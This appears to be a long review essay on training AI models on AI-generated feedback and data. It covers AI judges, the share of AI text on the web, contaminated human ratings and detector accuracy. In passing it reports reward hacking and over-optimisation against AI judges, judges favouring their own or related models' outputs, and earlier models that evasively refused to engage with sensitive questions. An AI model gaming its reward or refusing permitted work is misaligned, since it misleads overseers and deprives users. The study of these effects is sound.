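The curated-loop theorem predicts that if AI systems produce all the content and people only choose, quality should hold up or improve while less popular content disappears. The image experiments that support it used classifiers and colour formulas in place of people. Real people get bored, and they may pick something unusual because they have seen the usual thing too often. The reward of an output would then fall as it became common, and variety could survive. The theorem rules this out by assuming that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model and finds that this alters where the loop settles.

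A direct test would train a language model over at least five to ten generations, with real people choosing which outputs are reused. One version would use only AI-made content, another would add a fixed archive, and a third would add new human writing. The researchers would recruit groups whose tastes they had measured beforehand, vary the number of options, and ask each group in every generation how satisfied it was. They would need to compare results by group, because the average can rise while a minority loses everything it wanted. If every group stayed as satisfied with choices alone as with new human writing, that would be good evidence that choices are enough to keep the model in line with people's preferences.

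Facts need a separate test, in which the researchers could remove a set of facts from the first model's training data and check whether any came back in later generations. The theory implies that people's picks alone would restore a fact only if a model happened to guess it and someone recognised it as true. In another version, people could edit an output before picking it, which would show how much information a few written words can add.

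## What happens when AI systems supply the feedback

Choosing among outputs takes people's time, so developers have models do much of it. A preference judgement that a model makes for use in training is called AI feedback. The curated-loop theorem applies whether people or models choose, because it requires only that the choices follow some reward. When a model chooses, the outputs that remain are the ones it scores highest. Whether people also like those outputs depends on what the model has learned about people, and from whom.

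### From human raters to models that score themselves

The replacement of human judgement began with RLHF itself. In InstructGPT's final tuning, the reward model gave all the scores, so the contractors influenced this stage only through their earlier rankings.

Anthropic went further in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and then removed human judgements of harm from the process:

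1. The model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, criticised its own answers in the light of a written principle, and rewrote them. The team tuned a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model produced pairs of answers, and a separate model chose the less harmful one in each pair according to a principle drawn at random.
3. The team trained a reward model on these choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

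Under one of the 16 principles for the comparisons, the model chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A model can apply this principle only because it has read a great deal of text in which people show what they consider wise or polite. Most of the human information therefore entered through ordinary writing, before anyone wrote the principles. People also made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, alongside the 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, and wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

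*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) replaced all the human preference labels for a task with labels from a general-purpose language model. The researchers gave this model a text, two candidate responses and instructions like those for human raters, then recorded the probability it assigned to each response being better. Human input now came from the instructions, the texts and whatever the labeling model had learned in its own training. In one version, the model being trained started out identical to the labeling model.

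In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model to write and judge answers, so the judge changed during training as well. The model, based on Llama 2, wrote four answers to each new prompt, marked them out of five, and trained on pairs of its best and worst answers. The improved model then repeated the process. Human information entered at the start, through 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of marking. A model had written the marking examples, but the team kept only those that agreed with human rankings. The researchers' marking scheme also affected how well the model judged. Before any training in marking, the model ordered pairs of answers as people did 65.1 per cent of the time with this scheme, but only 26.6 per cent with another.

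Current practice mixes human and AI feedback, though the proportions are mostly secret. Lambert reports that AI judges now evaluate finished models as well as replacing human preference labels. They also score answers against rubrics, or lists of criteria, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of high-quality human ones.

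### The case for substitution

Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback improved models about as much as human feedback on two tasks. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the same model before that training 71 per cent of the time for summaries and 63 per cent for helpful conversation. The figures for human feedback were 73 and 64 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant. On a third task, evaluators judged 88 per cent of the answers harmless after AI feedback and 76 per cent after human feedback. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds of label brought no improvement over human labels alone, which suggests that they contained much the same information on these tasks.

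AI feedback is also easier to revise. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions, and a model trained on their choices often refused to engage. With written principles, Bai and colleagues could change the goal by editing a few sentences instead of buying new labels, and a model would apply the new wording to every pair of answers. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than the one trained on human labels. But the team had told these crowdworkers to prefer engaged answers to evasive ones, an instruction the earlier raters never received. Some of the advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than from the AI judge.

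The judges also seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. Lee and colleagues found that their best judge matched human choices on 78 per cent of pairs of summaries, and they cite an estimate of 73 to 77 per cent for agreement between people. However, they kept only pairs where the human rater was confident, so the judge faced easier cases.

Agreement is also a poor measure of whether a judge represents everybody. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer and the rest prefer another, two people chosen at random agree 58 per cent of the time. A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time, so it beats the human benchmark because it ignores the minority.

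A judge could avoid this by giving probabilities instead of verdicts. Both Anthropic and Google trained on such probabilities, and Bai and colleagues got much better results from them than from all-or-nothing labels. A probability of 0.7 could in principle record a 70–30 split in people's preferences, but it expresses the model's uncertainty about which answer is better, which may differ from the actual split.

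*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models respond to open-ended requests, and collected 25 independent human judgements for each item. Reward models and AI judges matched people's ratings less closely where individual tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. An AI judge can therefore agree closely with people on average and still judge poorly on the questions where minority preferences matter most.

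### What happens when a model trains against its judge

A judge that scores ordinary answers accurately can still fail once a model is trained to get high scores from it. Training searches for high-scoring answers, and some answers score highly only because the judge overrates them. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, tuned language models to score well on those, and then scored the results with the large model, treating its score as the true one.

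The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the distance between the tuned model and its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Under reinforcement learning, the true gain followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the initial benefit of tuning and $\beta$ the growing harm from the reward model's errors. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the tuned model is no better than the original. A developer who watches only the small reward model's score sees steady progress throughout.

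Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons performed barely better than chance. Above that threshold, using four times as many comparisons improved the models substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times brought no gain.

Fresh labels during training should also help, because a tuned model produces answers unlike those in the original comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance into $k$ stages and training a new reward model at each would increase the gain by $\beta d \log k$. At the distance where the gain from a single reward model would peak, four stages would give about 2.4 times as much. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test its prediction.

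The calculation also assumes that the fresh labels come from whoever defines success. If an AI judge supplies them, they can help the reward model predict the judge's ratings more accurately, but they can't correct the judge's errors about what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that tune a model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but didn't eliminate over-optimisation.

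The amount of feedback needed may be smaller than this suggests. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. The highest true gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If constants are ignored, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that quantity by only about 40 per cent. The exact law is uncertain, because a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model. Both curves imply steeply diminishing returns.

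This weakens the argument for collecting ever more human feedback, at least when the aim is a higher average score. It reveals little about minorities, because a single reward model represents one set of preferences, and an experiment that uses it in place of a population contains no disagreement between people to lose.

### Judges that favour related models

Some errors by AI judges are predictable before training begins. One is self-preference, in which a model scores its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could recognise their own summaries with some accuracy. When the researchers tuned models to get better at this, self-preference grew along with that ability.

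Using a different model as the judge doesn't always solve the problem. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model then judges the small one, it may reward traces of its own style. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tested cases where the judge and the model that wrote the training answers were the same, where one was developed from the other, and where both belonged to the same family. The judges favoured the models trained on those answers. The bias is hard to notice because the judge and the model it scores can have different names and sizes.

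A judge from an unrelated company may also have similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues compared more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and found strong similarities between answers from different developers' models. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river or a weaver. A panel of several such models is less independent than its size suggests. AI feedback need not be the cause of these similarities, because models also share much of their training text, and human raters' preference for familiar wording would make their answers more alike.

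### Random loss and systematic bias

The analogy with model collapse conflates two ways AI feedback could lose a preference. Rare preferences could disappear by chance, as rare items do when each model trains on a finite sample of the previous model's output. The AI judge could also have a consistent bias, which pushes the model in the same direction every round.

Suppose that 10 per cent of verdicts favour answers in a regional dialect, and that each new judge learns from 1,000 of the previous judge's verdicts. If every judge reproduces the proportions in the verdicts it learns from, chance typically moves the dialect's share up or down, with equal likelihood, by about three percentage points over ten rounds. If every judge instead misses a tenth of the verdicts that should favour the dialect, its share falls to about 3.5 per cent. With 100,000 verdicts per round, the random movement shrinks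 to about 0.3 points, but the bias still reduces the share to about 3.5 per cent.

Random loss and bias need different remedies. Larger samples and several independent judges reduce random loss, but neither helps against a bias that all the judges share. Developers can detect a shared bias only by comparing the judges' verdicts with those of people. Repeating the whole process from the same starting point would help distinguish the two causes, because random loss should remove different preferences in each run, while bias should remove the same ones.

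Theory gives a clear example of bias without any sampling error. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which a model's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model, the ideal result of one round is

$$p_{t+1}(y) \propto p_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. In the earlier example of two equally good jokes, the share of the more common one rises from 60 per cent to 69 per cent after one round, 84 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. This helps if the most probable answer is also the best, as it may be for an arithmetic problem, but for the jokes it only removes variety.

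The experiments also point mainly to bias. When Bai and colleagues trained a model too long against their AI-based reward model, the trained model became harsh towards users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. The team reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. This fix relied on people noticing the fault and judging how to correct it.

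The self-rewarding experiment produced both gains and warning signs. In the table below, the agreement column gives the share of answer pairs that the model ranked the same way people did, and the last column gives the model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

| Training | Agreement with people | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
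| Human-written answers only | 65.1% | – | – | 34.4 |
| The same, plus examples of marking | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1,092 | 35.5 |
| One round of self-scoring | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1,552 | 33.1 |
| Two rounds of self-scoring | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2,552 | 31.9 |

The model became a slightly better judge without new human labels, which would be unexpected if models simply decayed without human input. But the marking examples, selected with human rankings, had already raised agreement by 13.6 points, while two rounds of self-scoring added three. The answers also more than doubled in length. GPT-4 decided which answers won, and AI judges tend to favour long ones, so some of the apparent progress may be bias. Probably not all of it is, because the researchers' own blind ratings on 50 prompts also favoured the later models. Yuan and colleagues regard the scores on factual and reasoning tests as roughly stable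 and suggest that their training prompts had little to do with those tests.

Keeping the judge fixed and retraining it can both cause problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stays the same while the model improves stops giving useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. Yet in the experiment by Li, Sun and Deng, a judge trained repeatedly on its own verdicts came to reject nearly everything. In meta-rewarding, one proposed solution, the model also assesses its own judgements and trains on those assessments. This may help the model apply what it already knows, but it adds no information about what people want. Regularly adding a small number of human comparisons would allow the judge to change without training only on its own output.

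Experiments have run AI feedback for more than one generation, but they did not test whether rare preferences are lost. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-scoring and did not report results for groups with different tastes. Li and colleagues kept the answers fixed while the judge changed. AI feedback could plausibly cause minority preferences to be lost at random, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this.

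The closest formal treatment, Zhang and Chen's *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, concerns labels in general. It studies a chain in which each model labels the data for the next, and asks whether a later developer could still tell which variables matter. In the simplest case, each model learns from $r$ labelled examples with $p$ variables, where $r$ is smaller than $p$. Each round preserves, on average, a fraction $r/p$ of the remaining signal. With 50 examples and 100 variables, about 3 per cent of the original signal is left after five rounds. Eventually no method of selecting variables can do better than chance in the worst case, because the labels no longer contain information about the original signal.

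For human feedback, the variables might be features of an answer, such as its length or use of dialect. A judge that lost track of a feature would treat it as irrelevant, and later judges would inherit the omission. But the theory uses a linear model, and the main experiment used gene-expression data, so the result suggests that this could happen with human preferences but doesn't show that it does.

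Zhang and Chen also show that if a fixed share of the labels used to select variables is real, the same share of the original gap between relevant and irrelevant variables remains in the long run, on average. If people supplied a tenth of the labels, a tenth of the gap would survive, however many generations had passed. Detecting a gap that small takes roughly a hundred times as many labels as detecting the original gap, so the human labels may preserve a preference but leave it too weak for a developer to find.

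## How scarce and how contaminated human data has become

The results on recursive training depend on how much of the new data comes from people, and nobody can observe that share directly. Researchers estimate it for web pages with detectors, which are programs that judge from a text's wording whether AI wrote it. There is less evidence about paid ratings and survey answers, and outsiders know least about the conversations that AI companies record.

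### AI's share of web text

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, 2026) drew random samples of English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and ran each page through Open Pangram, a freely available detector of AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive and corrected its estimates for detector errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive instead. It took monthly samples of English websites from August 2022 to May 2025, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

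Two more counts come from companies that sell marketing services. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, Law (2025) reports results from a detector that his employer, Ahrefs, was about to release to customers. He gives no error rates for it. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* averages the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles.

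| Count | Pages examined | What counts as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, April 2025 | New English pages | Any AI text at all | 74% |
| Law, April 2025 | New English pages | Nothing but AI text | 2.5% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, mid-2025 | New English websites | Wholly or partly AI text | about 35% |
| Graphite, early 2026 | New English articles | Mostly AI text | 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English pages of any age | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
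| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pages of any age, all languages | Written or edited by AI | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English-only pages of any age | Written or edited by AI | 33% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how they define an AI page. Law's detector classified 72 per cent of pages as a mixture of human and AI text. If a page counts only when at least 41 per cent of it is AI text, his total falls from 74 per cent to between 28 and 39 per cent, depending on whether his breakdown refers to all pages or only the mixed ones. That range is much closer to the academic estimate for new websites in the same year.

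Old pages stay online, so AI's share of the whole web is lower than its share of newly published pages. Pew's two figures are consistent if about a quarter of all pages are newer than ChatGPT. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset. Pew also describes its 35 per cent figure as broadly in line with Dolezal and colleagues' figure. The agreement is looser than it looks, because Pew's figure covers all pages dated since late 2022, while the other covers new sites in mid-2025.

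The researchers also disagree about the trend. Graphite's estimate of AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A steady flow of new articles can't explain that acceleration. If a tenth of all pages were replaced every year and half the new ones were AI-written, the overall share would rise by 5 points in the first year, 4.5 in the second and about 4 in the third. The extra growth would have to come from faster turnover, from old pages rewritten with AI, or from non-article pages such as product descriptions.

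The estimates of 10 and 33 per cent for English pages are the hardest to reconcile, because both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, a month apart. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting only the share that the detector flagged, but correcting for the detector's errors would not close the gap. If the detector caught 72 per cent of AI text, as it did on one benchmark, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human pages, Pew's 10 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 13 per cent.

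Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of readable text, and only 58 per cent of the pages in the archive had that much. Even if Pew's sample contained as many short pages and the detector flagged none of them, excluding them would raise the corrected figure only to about 23 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from how each team set the detector. Visokay and colleagues' setting flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages from before 2022, and Pew's flagged about 1 per cent, so Pew's probably missed more AI text. But Pew also tested 62,370 pages with a commercial detector that flagged very few pre-ChatGPT pages, and got similar totals. Until somebody runs both methods on the same pages, a tenth and a third are best treated as a low and a high estimate.

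Even the high estimate is far below some earlier forecasts. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from Europol, the European police agency, predicted that AI's share of online content would reach 90 per cent by 2026. By most of these counts, people still write at least half of new pages. In the simplest theory, unlabelled synthetic text slows a model's improvement once people supply less than half of the new data.

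### Where AI text accumulates

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the 900 or so most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least central 90 per cent of domains. The gap hardly changed when the team compared pages of similar language, length and domain type. The two least central groups of domains accounted for 79 per cent of the growth in AI text since 2021, but they also hold about 71 per cent of the pages.

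The most central group accounts for about 4 per cent of pages, but 30 per cent when pages are weighted by their site's PageRank. Someone who follows links at random would therefore see less AI text than a random sample of pages contains. Graphite reports that mostly AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT results. It suspects that they also get less traffic, but did not measure this.

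Developers filter the archive before training, and a filter that favours well-linked sites removes a good deal of AI text. Government and university sites contain even less, at about 1 per cent in Pew's samples and 6 per cent by Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate. But a great deal of rare material comes from peripheral sites. Visokay and colleagues' examples of such sites include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. A site with few links doesn't necessarily hold rare material, since thousands of roofing contractors publish nearly the same page. Still, a developer who avoids contamination by keeping to central sites will lose some facts that no central site records.

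An AI-written page can also contain new human information. If the dog-walker asks a chatbot to write her page, she still supplies the prices and the streets she covers. The theory of collapse assumes that a synthetic sample contains only what the earlier model had learned, but her page contains more. A later model can learn little from it about how dog-walkers write, but the facts are as good as if she had written the page herself, provided the chatbot added none of its own.

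Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33 per cent of English pages are contaminated, compared with 17 per cent of pages with no English. The second figure is less certain because the detector caught only 36 per cent of the AI writing in non-English test texts, so the team had to scale up the number of flagged pages considerably. The test texts also came from models of around 2023 and covered only some of the languages in the sample. For a language with little text online, a modest amount of undetected AI writing could matter more than a large amount does for English.

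### How much human text is left to use

Besides contamination, developers may face a shortage of human text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. It projects that, if the growth trend in training sets continues, developers will be training on the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

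The size of the stock has only a modest effect on the projected date, because training sets have grown exponentially. If they grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, a stock ten times larger lasts only about two and a half years longer. The date depends more on whether this growth continues, and developers can slow the growth by using synthetic data or by using computing power in other ways.

Running out in this sense means that developers could no longer improve a model just by adding more public human text, though they could go on training on the same stock. The risk of model collapse then depends mainly on what they add instead. If they add checked answers to mathematics problems, the earlier results on verifiers apply. Adding unchecked AI text carries the risks of a self-consuming loop, though the human stock would still be in the mixture.

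Website owners have also begun to withhold text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the terms of service and robots.txt files of 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. Site owners use robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Between 2023 and 2024, restrictions in these files came to cover about 5 per cent of all tokens in C4, a widely used set of web text, and 28 per cent of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4's tokens.

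These percentages measure what site owners permit, but crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file. Owners can also license their text to some companies and refuse others. The restrictions therefore affect who may train on human writing more than how much of it exists. They may also distort the measurements of AI text, because Common Crawl omits pages behind a login or on sites that block its crawler. If owners who pay people to write are more likely to block crawlers, the archive will look more machine-written than the web as a whole.

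### Fewer public questions and answers

People can now privately ask a chatbot for help they once sought from strangers in public. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that if people stop creating knowledge independently of the models, nothing will be left to drive the models' progress.

The most careful measurement concerns Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its activity with that of similar Russian- and Chinese-language sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to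 these sites. Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT, so the fall in its raw totals would overstate the effect of AI.

The amount of information lost when a site's posts fall by a quarter depends on which posts disappear. Suppose a site receives 1,000 questions a month, and 700 repeat questions already answered there. If 250 of these repeats move to chatbots, a later model loses almost nothing, because the answers are in the archive. The loss is greater if the 250 questions that move include the first reports of a fault in new software, because the archive doesn't contain that information.

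Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found some evidence that the missing posts were not just the easy ones. Votes on posts did not change significantly, and experienced and inexperienced users cut back to a similar extent. If only beginners' questions had disappeared, the remaining posts should have received better votes, and experienced users should have posted about as much as before. But the decline was larger for the most popular programming languages, which the archive already covers best. Votes are also a crude measure of how useful a post would be for training a model. Counting how often posts gave the first public answer to a new problem would be a better test.

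Wikipedia is losing readers, though less dramatically. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. It linked the decline to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often with information from Wikipedia, and to people looking for information on social media. Existing articles remain, but editors begin as readers, so fewer visits could lead to fewer contributors some years later. Page views can't show whether this has happened.

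AI text has entered Wikipedia too. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used detectors set to flag only 1 per cent of older articles. These detectors flagged more than 5 per cent of new English articles from August 2024. The researchers treated this figure as a lower bound because the detectors also miss some AI text.

### Raters and respondents who use AI

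Contamination is harder to justify when developers or researchers pay for human judgement. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. They recorded keystrokes, which can show whether a worker pasted text or typed it, and trained a classifier to recognise AI summaries. They estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

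This was a small experiment with a task that suits chatbots especially well, so the percentage doesn't apply to all crowd work. A worker who only has to click on the better of two answers saves less time by using a chatbot. However, the finding dates from 2023, when fewer people used chatbots and they were worse.

In surveys, the concern has moved from people who get help from AI to programs that take part on their own. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that answered questionnaires in the character of an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks that researchers use to weed out careless or automated respondents. This shows that the usual checks can't keep such programs out. It doesn't establish how many respondents in commercial panels are programs, which people would need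 to know to judge how far to trust the panels.

A modest share of AI answers can do more damage to feedback than to web text, because the answers may all err in the same direction. Suppose that 10 per cent of raters prefer answers in a regional dialect, and that 40 per cent of raters in both groups pass their tasks to a model that always chooses the answer the majority prefers. The dialect then receives 6 per cent of the votes instead of 10. Collecting more ratings in the same way would not correct this. A company that employs its own raters can watch them work, interview them or check a sample of their judgements under supervision, but someone who downloads a dataset of "human" preferences can do none of these things.

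### More private records than ever

Public sources are shrinking or becoming contaminated, but AI companies now receive more direct information from people than any developer did before. About half of American adults use chatbots and 24 per cent do so every day, according to Bestvater and colleagues. By July 2025, 700 million users were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). For comparison, InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts.

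Some of these messages record what a person wants more precisely than a ranking can, although most are not judgements and many reveal little about the person's wishes. If someone asks an AI agent to sort a list of customers and then writes "no, newest first", the log contains the request, the mistake and the correction. An agent that works in a person's files can also record whether the person kept the result, changed it or threw it away. These logs may preserve part of what Stack Overflow has lost, since a programmer who describes a new fault to a chatbot may later add whether the proposed fix worked.

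Chatbot logs can't entirely replace public exchange. On a forum, other people who know the answer can reply, and anyone can correct them. In a private conversation, the user often has only the model to rely on, so a question it can't answer may stay unanswered. Users also choose questions they expect the system to handle. If someone gives up on getting good answers in her dialect, later logs won't show that she still wants them, and the logs contain nothing from people who avoid chatbots.

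Conversation logs also differ from the public web in who can access them. Anyone could download the public web, and independent researchers could measure what it contained. A handful of companies hold the logs, under privacy rules and user settings that limit what they may train on. A university or a small developer could therefore face a serious shortage of human data while the largest companies have more than they can use. The logs can also be contaminated, because programs as well as people send requests to AI systems. The company that runs the service is in the best position to tell them apart, for instance by how quickly and how often an account sends messages.

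### What detection can recover

It is easier to estimate how much AI text a collection contains than to identify which pages are AI-written. If researchers know how often a detector mistakes human text for AI text and how often it misses AI text, they can correct the total without knowing which pages it got wrong. But a developer who wants to remove AI text has to rely on the detector's result for each page.

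Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detected 72 per cent of AI text on one benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of older English pages. If 250 of 1,000 English pages contained AI text, filtering with those error rates would remove 180 of the AI pages and 34 of the 750 human ones. AI's share would fall from 25 to about 9 per cent, a worthwhile improvement for the loss of so few human pages.

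The same detector wrongly flags more human text on some kinds of page. It flagged 28.5 per cent of pages from before 2022 that combined English with another language, though practically all text was human then. A developer who filtered with it would discard more than a quarter of the human writing on such pages, including some from communities whose language and knowledge are already rare in the data. Binoculars, a detector that works differently, flagged only 2.8 per cent of the same pages. A poorly chosen filter can therefore remove part of the tail before any model has trained on the data.

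A second detector helps less than one might hope, because a text that escapes one detector is more likely to escape the other. On a benchmark of 2,891 AI texts, Open Pangram and Binoculars each missed about 28 per cent. Based on the counts that Visokay and colleagues give, about 13 per cent of the texts escaped both detectors, compared with less than 8 per cent if their mistakes had been unrelated.

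Detection also becomes harder when people try to avoid it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tested three commercial detectors on passages from three leading models. The detectors missed at most 1 per cent of the passages when the prompt was a few plain words. When the models were given five passages by one author and asked to imitate the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the passages, and 24 to 29 per cent of the scientific ones. Graphite measured miss rates below 2 per cent for its detectors, but it tested them on articles written from short summaries with no attempt at disguise. If many publishers disguise their AI articles, Graphite's count of them is too low.

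Simple signs of AI writing go out of date as well. Bestvater and colleagues found that some words that AI models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled in frequency between early 2023 and late 2025, then became slightly less common in early 2026, while em dashes kept increasing. Such counts can reveal a change across millions of pages, but they can't prove anything about a single author. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues cite the case as a warning against treating a detector's output as proof.

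When people and models write a text together, there may be no single answer to who wrote it. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with language models, in which the models typically produced about three quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of them and Binoculars 34 per cent. Neither detector can show whether the ideas came from the person. Detectors also cannot replace forum answers that people never wrote, or show whether someone writing without a model took an opinion from a chatbot.

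A reliable date is often a better guide to whether a person wrote a text than an AI detector is. Text that an archive captured before November 2022 is almost certainly human, whatever its style. For newer text, developers would need records of the writing process, such as keystroke logs or supervised writing sessions, which are expensive to collect and intrusive for the writers.

Nobody seems to have demonstrated model collapse in a deployed model. Dolezal and colleagues tested six feared effects of AI text on the web, and The Decoder reports that only two held up statistically, a narrower range of meaning and a shift towards positive language. These findings suggest that published text is becoming more uniform, but they don't show that models trained on it have lost anything. Different companies' models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, but this isn't evidence of collapse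 either, because it has other possible causes.

The absence of a known case offers limited reassurance, because early collapse affects rare content and most public tests measure common skills. A direct test would ask successive versions of a model the same questions about obscure but well-documented subjects. If later versions did worse, the developer would have to retrain one without the AI-generated text to find out whether that text was the cause. Only the companies that built the models have the data to do this.

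## Whether people who use AI still supply an independent signal

The results on fresh human data assume that models have no effect on the people who supply it. If people have absorbed some of a model's errors, even their unaided writing does less to correct the model.

A shared influence also makes a large group less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, and 5 per cent of the variance in their answers comes from an error they all took from the same chatbot. Their average is then about as accurate as that of 20 people who answered independently, and asking a million people would hardly improve it. The size of this effect depends on how much people absorb from AI systems and whether they keep it when they work alone.

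### Stories and essays written with AI help

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Writers were randomly assigned to get no AI help, the option to request one opening idea from GPT-4, or the option to request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings by 8 per cent for novelty and 9 per cent for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story seemed). The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a creativity test, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

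The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale of similarity in meaning, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.9 points closer to the average of the others in its group, and access to five moved it 0.7 points closer. Each shift is about a tenth of the range of scores among unaided stories, which was only about 8 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers as a group get less variety.

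AI help can also draw one group's writing towards another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write short English texts about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, plus an email asking for leave. Some of them saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Indian texts moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than American texts moved towards the Indians'.

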